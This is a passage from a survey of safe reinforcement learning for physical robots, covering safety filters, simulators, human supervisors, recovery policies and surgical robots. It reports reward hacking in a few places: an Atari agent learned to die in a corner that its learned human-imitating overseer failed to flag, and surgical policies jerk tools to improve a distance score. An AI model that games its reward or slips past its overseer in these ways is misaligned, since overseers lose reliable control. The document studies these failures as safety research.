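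The program that builds the shield calculates the figure of 93. It treats the problem as a game between the robot and its surroundings, and assumes the worst behaviour that the description of the surroundings allows. It rules out every state that breaks a rule, then every state from which the surroundings could force a breach. The shield allows only actions that keep the robot within the remaining states. The tank game had 602 states, and the program built its shield in less than a second. A shield that kept a simulated car from hitting walls took two seconds to build.

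The engineers have to describe the surroundings with a finite number of states. The description can be coarse; for the car, it only had to record which sides were within 60 pixels of a wall. But it has to include everything that could happen. If water could enter the tank at 3 litres a second, for example, the description has to include that rate, because opening the valve at 93 litres could then make the tank overflow. The number of states can also become large, because the program combines every state of the surroundings with every state of the rules.

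### Computing the whole safe region

Reachability analysis applies similar reasoning to continuous motion. Let g(s) be the robot's present safety margin, such as its distance from the nearest obstacle, with negative values for failure. A computer repeatedly calculates

V(s) = min{g(s), max over a of V(s′)},

where s′ is the state that follows action a. Once the values stop changing, V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible. If the surroundings are uncertain, the calculation uses the worst next state for each action. The states where V(s) isn't negative make up the largest possible safe region, so a filter that uses V needs to step in only when an action would leave that region.

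This method is hard to use for robots with many state dimensions because the number of values it needs grows exponentially. With 100 grid points per dimension, three dimensions need a million values and six need a trillion. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* puts the method's limit at six dimensions. An arm with six joints has twelve, because its state includes each joint's speed as well as its angle.

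### Checking for a way out

A predictive filter checks whether the robot could still reach safety after the proposed action, which avoids mapping the whole region. Kim and colleagues compare three methods that use a known backup manoeuvre, such as braking, and a set of states where the robot can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still away from traffic.

*Model predictive shielding* simulates one step of the policy followed by the backup manoeuvre. If the simulated robot stays safe and reaches one of the safe resting states, the real robot takes the policy's action. Otherwise, it carries out the backup. *Gatekeeper* also tests longer periods under the policy before the backup begins, and selects the longest safe one. Backup CBF uses points along the simulated backup path to set barrier conditions, and finds the action closest to the policy's that satisfies them.

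These methods check whether the backup would be safe, so they can be too cautious when continuing is safe but stopping isn't. Suppose a delivery robot needs three seconds to cross a lane, and the next forklift is five seconds away. Model predictive shielding keeps the robot out of the lane, because braking after one more step would leave it in the forklift's path. Gatekeeper can let the robot cross after checking that driving for three seconds and then braking is safe. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper allows the policy's action whenever model predictive shielding does, and sometimes when it doesn't. But gatekeeper has to run more simulations and predict the forklift's motion further ahead.

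| Filter | What engineers must supply | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | A model of motion, and a function that always leaves a safe action | A small optimisation at every step |
| Logical shield | Rules, and a finite description of the surroundings | Solving a game in advance |
| Reachability analysis | A model of motion, with limits on any disturbances | A grid over all states, practical up to about six dimensions |
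| Predictive filter | A model of motion, a backup manoeuvre and safe resting states | One or more simulations at every decision |

### Learned filters and cameras

A neural network can approximate V when there are too many dimensions for a grid. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tested this with a simulated car that had more than 40 sensor readings. Reinforcement learning trained one network to estimate V and another as the fallback policy. One version of the filter used only the estimate of V. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car stopped safely.

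In five training runs on each of two tasks, the version that simulated the fallback had no violations. The version that relied on the estimate had some, but fewer than Constrained Policy Optimization or an algorithm that ended the episode after each violation. So a learned filter can be much safer if a direct check backs it up. But the walls and pillars in these tasks never moved, so a stopped car was always safe. The guarantee also required the simulated check to match the world the car drove in, and no simulation of a physical car is that accurate.

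Engineers can also train a network to learn the shape of a hazard. In the talk *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Liu describes a network that estimates the distance from any point to a person's body in a given pose. Networks often make poor estimates far from their training data, so at long range the method uses the distance to a single central point instead. Combined with ATACOM, the method let a robot hold a cup upright and avoid a person in a shared workspace. Liu says its limitations include the need for data on many human and robot movements, and training that covers only one specialised task.

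Cameras add another source of error, because the filter has to estimate its safety margin from an image. If a person is 0.3 m from the arm but the filter estimates 0.5 m, it permits 0.4 m/s when the correct limit is 0.2 m/s. Guerrier and colleagues add that extracting a safety margin from many sensor readings can take a lot of extra computation.

Even when a policy acts on images, the filter that corrects it may rely on other data. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a policy to play the submarine game *Seaquest* from images of the screen, and their shield prevented it from running out of oxygen or surfacing too early. But the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A household robot would have to infer the position of a child's hand from its sensors, even when a pan hid the hand from view.

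### How a filter affects learning

A robot never sees the results of actions its filter blocks. If the filter wrongly treats a firm grip on a cup as dangerous, the robot can't discover that the grip works, however long it practises.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that the best policy with a perfect filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never causes a failure. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the robot out of the largest possible safe region, so the policy can still choose every safe action. Any learning algorithm that converges without the filter also converges with it. The theorem requires every episode to start in the safe region, and the rules that govern the surroundings and the filter must not change.

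Few real filters are perfect, but a good approximation can even speed up learning. In one of the two car tasks, the car was rewarded for driving quickly around a circle inside a square wall. It learned much faster with the filter that simulated the fallback, probably because it spent less of its practice hitting the wall. The filter helped less in the other task, where the direct route to the goal was often free of obstacles.

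A policy may also come to depend on its filter. Suppose the policy controlling the arm near the person always proposes 0.8 m/s and the filter always cuts this to 0.4 m/s. If the learning algorithm credits the reward to the proposal, nothing trains the policy to propose a lower speed, and the arm will approach at 0.8 m/s if the filter ever fails. Alshiekh and colleagues considered penalizing the policy for each unsafe proposal, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy will be safe. They conclude that the filter has to stay on after training, with or without the penalty. The penalty can also reduce performance. In a simulated maze with a moving opponent, only a robot trained with the filter and no penalty found the best route.

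Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, had the policy learn from the corrected action. After each round of learning, they trained a second network to reproduce the filter's past corrections and added its output to the policy's next proposal. In a pendulum task, the early policy pushed the pendulum to the edge of its safe region, and the filter's barrier function held it there. By the last round, the combined proposal was safe without correction. This method makes the robot less dependent on the filter, though a new situation could still lead to an unsafe proposal.

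Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) note in *Safety Filtering While Training* that adding a safety filter only after training often reduces performance and robustness. The policy may keep proposing an action that the filter rejects, which can make the robot jerk back and forth. In simulations and tests with a small physical drone, they found that training with the filter improved performance because the policy learned to account for it.

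### ATACOM and directional constraints

ATACOM builds safety into the actions from which the policy chooses. For a limit of the form k(s) ≤ 0, it adds a number μ, which measures how much room is left before the limit, so that

k(s) + μ = 0.

The combinations of s and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface, the *constraint manifold*. ATACOM turns each action into a movement along this surface. As μ approaches zero, movement toward the limit shrinks to zero, but the robot can still move sideways. ATACOM also compensates for outside motion, such as an approaching obstacle, and steers the robot back if it drifts off the surface. It needs a model of the robot and formulas for the limits, but it doesn't need a backup manoeuvre or optimisation at each step.

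Liu and colleagues tested the method on a physical arm with seven joints that played air hockey. The policy scored on 87% of attempts in simulation but on only 12% with the real table, where small differences in the arm and the airflow spoiled its aim. The arm then practised for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back. After 500 episodes it played worse than at the start, because its value estimates from simulation didn't fit the real table. By the end it scored on 71% of attempts, compared with 30% for an existing planning method, and the largest breach of a limit in the evaluations was close to zero. This is strong evidence that a robot can explore safely at speed, although in this test the table was fixed, the limits were known and no person was within reach.

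The original ATACOM design also slows movement away from a limit. If the arm is near the edge of the table and ATACOM cuts its speed toward the edge to a fifth, it cuts the speed away from the edge by the same factor. The robot can therefore linger where it has the least room to explore.

Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, correct this with ATACOM-DC. At each step:

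1. The method compensates for motion that the robot's action doesn't cause.
2. The policy proposes an action.
3. The method calculates whether the action would bring the robot closer to each limit.
4. It ignores the limits from which the robot would move away, and adjusts the action for the others.

They proposed this for any number of limits at once, and argue that it keeps the original safety guarantee if the model and limits are exact. They tested it in simulation on air hockey with a seven-joint arm, a simpler version with three joints, and a drone that followed a moving target around a pillar. Across 15 runs per experiment, the robots learned faster than with the original ATACOM in all three tasks and generally performed better at the end. Breaches of the limits stayed close to zero with both methods. The directional version had more breaches early in training, when it allowed freer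 movement, but usually had the same number or fewer later.

A standard algorithm without constraints failed to learn the seven-joint task at all, so limits can guide exploration as well as restrict it. The faster strokes in that task caused some small breaches of the limits, which Magliano and colleagues attribute to a model that left out the motors' torque and the low-level controller. They haven't shown that the directional version can learn on a physical robot.

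### Wrong models and missing hazards

A filter applies the same model and list of hazards to every action, so it repeats any mistake in them. Liu and colleagues tested this in simulated air hockey by giving ATACOM the wrong top speed for the arm. When the speed was too high, ATACOM issued commands the arm couldn't carry out, which generally led to more breaches than an underestimate did. Underestimates made the arm slower and less successful. Even with the correct speed, 0.1% of episodes included a breach, mainly because the controller sent only 50 commands a second and the arm didn't follow them perfectly.

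Engineers can allow for a model's errors if they know roughly how large they might be. Cheng and colleagues widened the barrier's safety margin according to the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, then narrowed it as data came in. In the pendulum task, the filter started with values for mass and length that were both 40% too high, yet the pendulum never left its safe region. In another simulation, a car with a crude model of itself and the surrounding drivers had no safety violations with the filter, while almost every trial without it included a collision. One version of the car never learned to drive well but still avoided collisions, which is an advantage of separating the filter from the policy.

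These replies work for errors whose size someone anticipated. Cheng and colleagues also assumed that they already had a valid safe region, which is hard to compute. When no safe action exists, their filter picks the action that breaks the condition least, so the robot may leave the region only slightly. A small breach could be acceptable for a pendulum but might matter a great deal if the limit protects an artery.

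Alshiekh and colleagues reply that some model of danger is unavoidable, as the "Heaven or Hell" problem also implies. This answers the objection that other methods could manage without prior knowledge, but any particular filter's knowledge could still be wrong.

A hazard missing from the filter is harder to deal with than an inaccurate model. The filter for the arm near a person would let the arm swing a pan of boiling water past a child, as long as the arm itself kept its distance. Neither a wider safety margin nor a better model of the arm would reliably prevent a splash, because nothing in the filter represents hot water. Engineers can add limits only for hazards they think of, and each new limit makes it more likely that the robot will sometimes have no permitted action.

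*Human-AI Safety* proposes combining filters with the broader knowledge in generative AI models. In its example, an AI assistant about to suggest heating food in a bowl specifies a microwave-safe bowl instead. A formula for distance could not detect that hazard. But a robot would need the same knowledge in a form it could check before every movement.

Liu acknowledges in the talk that, for now, someone has to choose ATACOM's limits and carefully verify them for each task. Liu also says that a robot can explore safely throughout training if engineers know both the limits and how the robot moves, but can only aim to have a safe policy by the end if they know neither.

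## Simulators, recorded data, human supervisors and recovery policies

A safety filter needs checked limits and a checked model of motion. Engineers who have neither can still reduce the number of real trials, or have a person or a second policy take over when a trial goes badly. Many projects combine these measures. For example, a robot might learn from demonstrations, practise in a simulator and finish training on hardware while an operator watches.

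### Training in many simulators

The sim-to-real gap has many causes. For example, floor friction changes with dust and damp, and a simulator may leave out the delay in a motor. *Domain randomisation* trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, each with randomly chosen friction, mass or motor strength. A policy that works in all of them is more likely to work on the real robot.

A robot trained on many versions of a simulator to keep harm below a limit may still be unsafe in the real world, because the limit usually applies to the average over all versions. Suppose a robot is allowed an average of 0.1 collisions per episode and trains on ten simulated floors. If it never collides on nine of them and collides once per episode on the slipperiest, its average is exactly 0.1, which meets the limit. But if the real floor is as slippery as that one, the robot will collide in every episode.

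As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, proved how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

C_real ≤ C_sim + D · γL / (1 − γ).

C_sim is the average cost in the simulators. D is the average distance between the robot's simulated and real positions after the same action, and L is the most that the expected cost can change per unit of distance. A γ of 0.99 multiplies the mismatch by 99. If L is 0.5 collisions per metre, a mismatch of 1 mm per step could add about 0.05 collisions, or half the budget in the example.

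Nobody can measure D before the robot has moved in the real world, so SPiDR estimates the danger from disagreement among simulators. At each step of training:

1. The policy chooses an action, and one simulator carries it out.
2. Several other simulators with different physical settings carry out the same action from the same state.
3. The algorithm calculates v, the variance of the resulting states.
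4. It adds λv to the cost of the action, where λ sets the degree of caution.

Suppose a car brakes at low speed, and three simulators predict that it will stop 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres from a wall. At high speed they predict 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres. The average is the same, but the variance rises from 0.01 to 0.25, so the penalty is 25 times as large and the policy learns to approach more slowly. SOOPER, the method with a cautious fallback, penalises uncertainty in a similar way but keeps learning on the real robot, whereas SPiDR learns only in simulation.

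Tests by As and colleagues compared SPiDR with ordinary domain randomisation on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. Domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation but broke it badly on both real robots, while SPiDR met it on both. The car also earned more reward with SPiDR, because the more cautious policy stopped overshooting its target. The four-legged robot completed all its walking trials with SPiDR, but only 12% with a rival method designed for uncertain physics, and it fell in the rest. Each policy had only ten walking trials, though, and ten trials without a fall are compatible with a true fall rate as high as 26%.

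The safety proof requires λv to be at least as large as the term for the real mismatch, so someone has to judge how wrong the simulators could be. If the simulators share a mistake, their predictions will agree and v will stay low. For example, v stays low as the robot walks onto a wet patch of floor that none of the simulators includes. Zhang and colleagues list transfer from simulation under safety constraints as an open challenge for robots that work in contact with objects.

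Engineers can also build a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of one particular robot and its workspace. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), an operator gave demonstrations only when the twin detected a failure, and didn't have to supervise the training. One 60-minute session supplied two sets of demonstrations. Success in evaluation averaged between 83% and 100% with either set. Failed attempts in the twin couldn't cause a collision with the physical robot.

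### From recordings to real practice

An algorithm that learns only from recordings has to estimate the value of some actions that nobody tried. If it overrates one, no new trial corrects the mistake, and the robot may take that action as soon as the policy controls it. Many offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or give unfamiliar actions a low value. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failure-Aware RL* that when a policy trained on recordings goes on to learn online, standard methods often make it much worse, because the robot starts to reach situations the recordings didn't cover.

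One remedy is to change the policy only a little at a time. A common way to do this is to maximise the average of

min{ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A}.

Here ρ is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and A is how much better the action turned out than expected. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose a successful grip 10% of the time. Raising that probability above 12% in the same round does not improve the objective any further. Much like the trust region in Constrained Policy Optimization, clipping limits the change in behaviour but does not directly limit harm.

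In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) used this objective on eight real tasks, including pouring, folding towels and juicing oranges. The robots first imitated human demonstrations, which gave an average success rate of 67.8%. They then ran their policies, added the results to the recordings and learned from the enlarged collection, which raised the average to 91.8%. A short period of online learning dealt with the remaining rare failures, and the final policies succeeded in all 1,000 test episodes. Lei and colleagues kept the online stage short because it needed the most tuning, resets and approvals on real hardware.

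These results are strong evidence that a robot can do most of its learning between trials, but weaker evidence about safety. An episode that an operator stopped for safety earned the same reward of 0 as one that ran out of time, so the success rates don't distinguish near misses from ordinary task failures. The juicing robot later served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure, but its policy was fixed by then, so it was no longer exploring.

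### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted an agent to learn without a single catastrophe, by which they meant an action that its overseer would not accept even at the start of training. They doubted that simulators would be enough, because nobody can accurately simulate people in many tasks, and tasks that involve people are the most dangerous. Their own tests used three Atari video games in which they declared certain events catastrophic, such as moving the paddle in *Pong* too close to the bottom of the screen. The procedure had three stages:

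1. For 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones. The agent received a penalty for each action the person blocked.
2. A neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate the person's decisions.
3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the game ran at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours.

The agents learned *Pong* and *Space Invaders* without a catastrophe. Agents in a comparison group received large penalties for catastrophes after the human stage, but nothing blocked them from causing one, and they never completely stopped. In *Pong*, this was because the agent forgot to avoid the forbidden zone as it went on learning and had to enter it again to relearn the penalty.

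*Road Runner* was harder. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, which the Blocker was supposed to prevent. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed, apparently because the Blocker didn't classify that position as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of what it had been. Even then the agent died about once in 10,000 frames, compared with once in 200 without oversight. A learned overseer can thus be reliable on the cases a person showed it and still fail when reward leads the agent to other cases.

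Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour as

time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

The safer an agent already is, the longer a person has to watch it to collect examples of what to block. In *Pong*, the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophic frames. A person took 0.8 seconds per frame and one frame in 166 was catastrophic, so collecting the examples took about 4.4 hours. Once an agent has learned to avoid the danger, only about one frame in 100,000 is catastrophic, and collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days of continuous watching.

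### Corrections that become training data

Later systems gave the operator a larger part in the learning. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator takes control with a hand-held device when the robot gets stuck or heads for a state from which it can't recover. The algorithm stores these corrections both with the original demonstrations and with the robot's own experience. It draws half of each training batch from each store, so a correction usually counts for more than an ordinary attempt. The robots reached 100% success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on tasks such as fitting computer memory and assembling a shelf, and after six hours on threading a timing belt.

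For tasks that involved contact, a low-level controller also limited the arm's commands so that it could try random actions without pressing too hard. When a robot learned to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, Luo and colleagues considered live corrections from the operator impractical and used 30 recorded demonstrations instead.

HIL-SERL can demand a lot of attention from its human operator. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with three systems that automate part of the operator's job, on five real tasks including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel.

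| System | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

UniIntervene++ learns when to leave the policy in control and when to use one of two automatic helpers. One steers the arm back toward a successful demonstration, and the other runs a program of movements for the task, such as reopening the gripper and trying the grasp again. The system periodically withholds help to measure how well the policy performs alone. As a robot learned to move a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91%. Training took 29 to 131 minutes per task.

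Most of the reduction in human work came from moving that work to programs. The automatic helpers still controlled more than half of all training steps on average. Without the program of movements, the final success rate was zero on both tasks that Lin and colleagues used for this comparison. So someone had to put knowledge of each task into the system, though not necessarily knowledge of what was dangerous. In the ring task, a person controlled the arm for only about 24 seconds of the 131 minutes, mostly early in training, when the policy might enter unsafe states. However, that person had to be available to take over throughout.

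In other recent projects, too, robots needed less human control as they improved. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), one trained operator stepped in when failure was imminent but still avoidable. The share of steps under human control fell from 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator supervised all 1,009 episodes, and the robot and operator together completed 98% of them. The failures included mistakes the operator couldn't repair, such as knocking an object off the table.

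One person can also watch several robots. *Zetta-RSR* (2026) reports sessions of six to seven hours in which one operator supervised four robots as they made 600 attempts. By comparison, two people had spent 64 person-hours recording 600 demonstrations by hand. The comparison leaves out the labour of preparing the simulators that the project also used, and the saving depends on the robots rarely needing help at the same time. Gao and colleagues warn that fewer interventions can reduce cost but undermine safety if the robot doesn't get the help it needs.

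Operators make mistakes too. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely supervised three simulated tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Such corrections may be good enough for teaching a task, because the algorithm can treat them as hints, but they are a poor basis for safety, because an operator who reacts to stalled progress may not stop a robot that is moving quickly toward an accident.

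Some supervision can wait until after the robot's attempt. In *VR-DAgger* (2026), a supervisor reviewed two-second clips in which the policy was uncertain instead of watching whole attempts, which cut the time per recorded correction by about 40%. Reviewing afterwards helps a robot learn from a mistake, but it can't prevent damage during a real attempt.

Taking control from a robot can itself be risky. *PAKT* (2026) describes an arm whose policy pauses while an operator holds down a button and guides the arm by hand or with a control device. The system first sets the arm's target to its current position, which makes the arm less likely to jerk but doesn't guarantee a limit on the worst-case force.

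### Learning to reset and recover

A robot that could undo its own actions would need less supervision. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, one to do a task and the other to restore the starting position. Before each action, the algorithm estimated how likely the reset policy was to succeed if the robot took that action. If the chance was too low, the reset policy took over immediately. As the robot learned to return from more places, it could explore further. Moldovan and Abbeel also required the robot to be able to return, but *Leave no Trace* uses a learned estimate of this ability, so it can handle tasks too complex for their exact calculations.

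In a simulated task where a robot pushed a puck, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. With a simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward, probably because the robot spent less time stuck at the bottom. But the reset policy learned from the robot's own experience, so early in training it could fail to recognise a cliff.

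Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, dealt with this by showing the robot examples of failure before it started. A network learned to estimate the risk of each action as

Q = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q′],

where c is 1 if the state breaks a limit and 0 otherwise, and Q′ is the risk at the next step. If γ is 0.9 and a collision is certain in 11 steps, Q is about 0.31. With a threshold of 0.3, a recovery policy would take over at that point. At ten steps a second, it would have about a second to avoid the collision.

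Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by the ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated settings, and three times on a da Vinci research robot, a surgical arm that had to reach a target without touching plastic obstacles. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the network had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to avoid it.

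Li and colleagues built on this method in 2026. Their system uses a learned model to simulate the next few steps, and switches to a recovery policy if the model predicts a failure that would need human help. An operator first spends a total of 30 to 60 minutes per task demonstrating the task, failures, and recoveries from near-failures. In three tasks on a real robot arm, with 50 training episodes each, the system had on average 73.1% fewer failures needing human help than learning without a recovery policy. The reward its policies earned also rose by an average of 11.3% over the training.

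In simulation the reduction averaged 43.6%, but the robot still had between about 880 and 3,400 failed episodes in a million steps, depending on the task. The method also needs recordings of failures, which limits where engineers can use it. An operator can push a block into a wall on purpose, and Li and colleagues only pretended that their block was fragile. Nobody would cut a patient's artery or hit a child with a car to collect examples, so those recordings would have to come from accidents, models or simulators.

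### How far a robot moves in one second

The algorithms that let a robot request a mentor's help depend on the answer arriving before the robot has to act. Saunders and colleagues could slow their games down to allow for this, but they ruled out having a human block unsafe actions in real tasks that are unavoidably fast. One second is a reasonable round figure for the time a person needs to notice a problem and respond, since their overseers took 0.8 seconds per frame in *Pong*. The speeds and distances below are illustrative.

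| Robot | Speed | Distance in one second | Nearby hazard | Time until contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 50 km/h | 14 m | Pedestrian 20 m ahead | 1.4 seconds |
| Household arm | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m | Child's hand 0.3 m away | 0.6 seconds |
| Surgical tool | 10 mm/s | 10 mm | Blood vessel 2 mm away | 0.2 seconds |

The surgical tool is by far the slowest, yet it leaves the supervisor the least time, because the time available depends on both the robot's speed and its distance from the hazard. A surgeon who reacted after one second would stop the tool 8 mm too far, and stopping wouldn't repair the vessel. Slowing the tool to 2 mm/s would give the surgeon a full second, but only if the vessel was visible and the tissue didn't move.

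A driver who reacts after one second has 6 metres left and needs about 13 metres to brake, so the car would still hit the pedestrian at roughly 36 km/h. Driving much more slowly would solve this on a test track but could create a hazard in fast traffic. The driver must also be paying attention, as the fatal 2018 crash of a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, showed.

The household arm is the easiest to slow down, because the main drawback would be a longer wait for the dishes. At 0.1 m/s it would take three seconds to reach the child's hand. An empty gripper might only bump the hand at that speed, but a knife or a hot pan could cause a serious injury. Slowing the arm also doesn't help once an object falls. A cup that slips from a worktop 0.9 metres high reaches the floor in 0.43 seconds, so a supervisor who needs a second to react can't save it, and an ordinary home may have no supervisor.

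Supervisors can compensate for the delay by stepping in early. In *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a talk on the Atari experiments, Evans says that some catastrophes are hard to block at the last moment, such as a truck speeding on a slippery road, and suggests blocking actions well before they become dangerous. But stepping in very early also gives the robot less practice, as an overcautious safety filter does.

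An automatic recovery policy can react faster than a person. The arm in Li and colleagues' experiments updated its observations and actions about five times a second, or once every 0.2 seconds. A delay of that length would reduce the distances in the table to 2.8 metres for the car, 10 centimetres for the household arm and 2 millimetres for the surgical tool, which could still reach the vessel.

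## Surgical robots

A surgical robot moves slowly, works in a small space and usually has an expert watching it. These conditions would suit supervised practice, except that many mistakes inside a patient are irreversible. The practical questions are how much a robot can learn elsewhere, and what it would need before it could keep learning in an operating theatre.

### Limits in newtons and millimetres

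The most common safeguard is a force threshold that halts the robot. Shahid and colleagues estimate that 20% to 25% of applied studies use one, and they give 2 to 5 newtons as the relevant range for grasping tissue or pulling it aside. They cite a robotic ultrasound system by Duan and colleagues, which pressed its probe against tissue with 0.5 to 5 newtons of force and had a limit of 10. Shahid and colleagues warn that such limits are specific to each application.

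A surgical robot has to grip a needle with more force than is safe for tissue. In *Hybrid Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Sensorless, High-Precision Force Regulation*, Fazzari, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for the gripper of a da Vinci, a robot that a surgeon steers from a console. The target force was 12.57 newtons, and a training episode ended if the force was off by more than 2.5 newtons, because the needle could then slip. The target is more than twice the upper limit for the tissue beside the needle, so even within a single stitch the robot needs two limits and has to detect which one it is holding.

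The contact area matters too. A force of five newtons spread over 50 square millimetres of gripper exerts a pressure of 0.1 newtons per square millimetre. The same force applied through an edge of 2 square millimetres produces 25 times that pressure.

Distance limits protect structures that the robot shouldn't touch. In *SSP*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested such limits on a physical robot. They placed a forbidden sphere with a 40 mm radius between the tool and a needle it had to pick up. For the task of cutting a tumour out of an artificial lung, they used a sphere with a 90 mm radius to represent the region around the blood vessels.

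Keyhole surgery adds strain at the incision, because the instruments enter through small cuts and each one has to pivot where it passes through the skin. If the robot's pivot point is 5 mm too deep and the instrument tilts by 30 degrees, the shaft pushes the edge of the cut sideways by about 3 mm. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports that one robot on the market, the Senhance, sets a digital pivot point to minimise torque there. Most surgical policies learn from images alone, and the camera usually points at the tip of the instrument, so these policies may get no sign of the strain.

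A robot can respect all these limits and still leave the patient worse off. Shahid and colleagues point out that the usual measures of robotic performance rarely correlate with blood loss, leaking joins between organs or speed of recovery. A learning robot can also exploit a gap in its reward. Shahid and colleagues describe policies that jerk the tool hard because this improves a distance score, even though it harms the tissue.

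### Tissue that changes under the tool

The robot in the stiffness example assumed that the material was equally stiff at every depth, which is often untrue of living tissue. A scarred liver is much stiffer than a healthy one, so data from one patient may mislead the robot when it operates on the next. Tissue also changes during the operation, because each cut removes some of what was holding it in place.

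Many surgical simulators treat anatomy as a uniform elastic object, and the fastest methods can't represent tissue that is stiffer in one direction than another or that has blood flowing through it. Shahid and colleagues add that current platforms don't routinely include bleeding, smoke from hot instruments or tool wear.

SOOPER and similar methods also require resets between trials, which are impossible with a patient. A second attempt on the same patient begins with tissue the robot has already cut or stretched, and an attempt on another patient begins with different anatomy. Both can supply useful data, but neither is the repeated trial that the theorems describe.

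### Stopping and handing over

Whether a surgical tool can safely freeze depends on what it is doing. A tool in open space can stop. A clamp on a bleeding vessel should hold still and stay closed, so cutting its power may be the wrong response. A gripper that holds tissue aside keeps squeezing while it is frozen, and Fazzari and colleagues note that too strong a grip can cut off the local blood supply. If a needle is halfway through tissue that moves as the patient breathes, a rigid arm could tear the tissue.

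A fallback policy for surgery therefore has to vary with the step, and the robot has to recognise the step correctly. Shahid and colleagues report that the best software for recognising the phase of a gallbladder operation is right a little over 90% of the time on a standard set of 80 videos. A robot that relied on such software could still choose the wrong fallback fairly often, and a phase is a much coarser unit than a single needle movement.

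Alternatively, the robot can give control to the surgeon. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of a policy on expert demonstrations of needle insertion. If the copies disagree too much, the system hands over control. A control barrier function also limits the tool's movement in case this test misses a danger. In a simulator, the system could detect unfamiliar situations, and the barrier function blocked actions such as pulling the needle out and tearing the wound.

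Once a robot's need for help has been detected, a surgeon still has to take over safely, and Shahid and colleagues call safe handover in the middle of a task unsolved. A surgeon who takes over a half-finished stitch first has to work out where the needle is and how tightly the tissue is stretched.

Distance makes handover harder. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, want robots in local hospitals to carry out parts of a procedure inside blood vessels while a specialist supervises remotely. The robot would pause if it detected a fault, and local staff would know when and how to step in. Local staff matter because the connection delays the specialist's response. In experiments that Shahid and colleagues cite, delays of 70 to 100 milliseconds measurably changed surgeons' performance, and delays of 100 to 150 milliseconds made the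 robot much harder to operate. If a tool would reach a vessel in 0.2 seconds, as in the earlier comparison of reaction times, a delay of 150 milliseconds uses up three quarters of that time before the surgeon begins to react.

### Where surgical robots practise

The August 2026 review by Shahid and colleagues gives the broadest picture of the field, but its count of 220 included studies needs care. The review also gives 220 as its total number of references, which include guidance documents and background reading. The searches ran until May 2025, and the reviewers later added a few studies from early 2026.

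The review's figure of fewer than 3% for applied studies with explicit safety methods is an estimate rather than a count. Elsewhere the review puts control barrier functions alone at 3% to 5% and safe or constrained learning as a whole at 5% to 10%. By any of these estimates, the methods are uncommon. The review also found no report of a reinforcement-learning policy operating autonomously in a living human. That finding is firmer, because such a trial would be hard to overlook.

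The table gives the review's rough estimates of how far researchers have taken their tests. A phantom is an artificial model of a body part.

| Most realistic test | Estimated share | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 65–70% | Suturing in several steps, 52% success | Sensor noise, delays, blood flow |
| Phantom or bench model | 15–18% | Moving a point inside soft material, about 73% success | Biological variation |
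| Animal tissue outside the body | 8–12% | Clipping and cutting in eight pig gallbladders, all successful | Bleeding, and the mechanics of living tissue |
| Live animal | 3–5% | Several keyhole tasks with one system | Human anatomy and disease |
| Human patient | Under 2% | None with autonomous reinforcement learning | |

These shares describe where researchers tested their robots, but the robots did nearly all their exploring in simulators. Researchers have usually finished training a policy before they test it on a phantom or an animal. A surgical robot that works on real tissue is therefore seldom an example of safe exploration, although it may show that exploration on real tissue was unnecessary.

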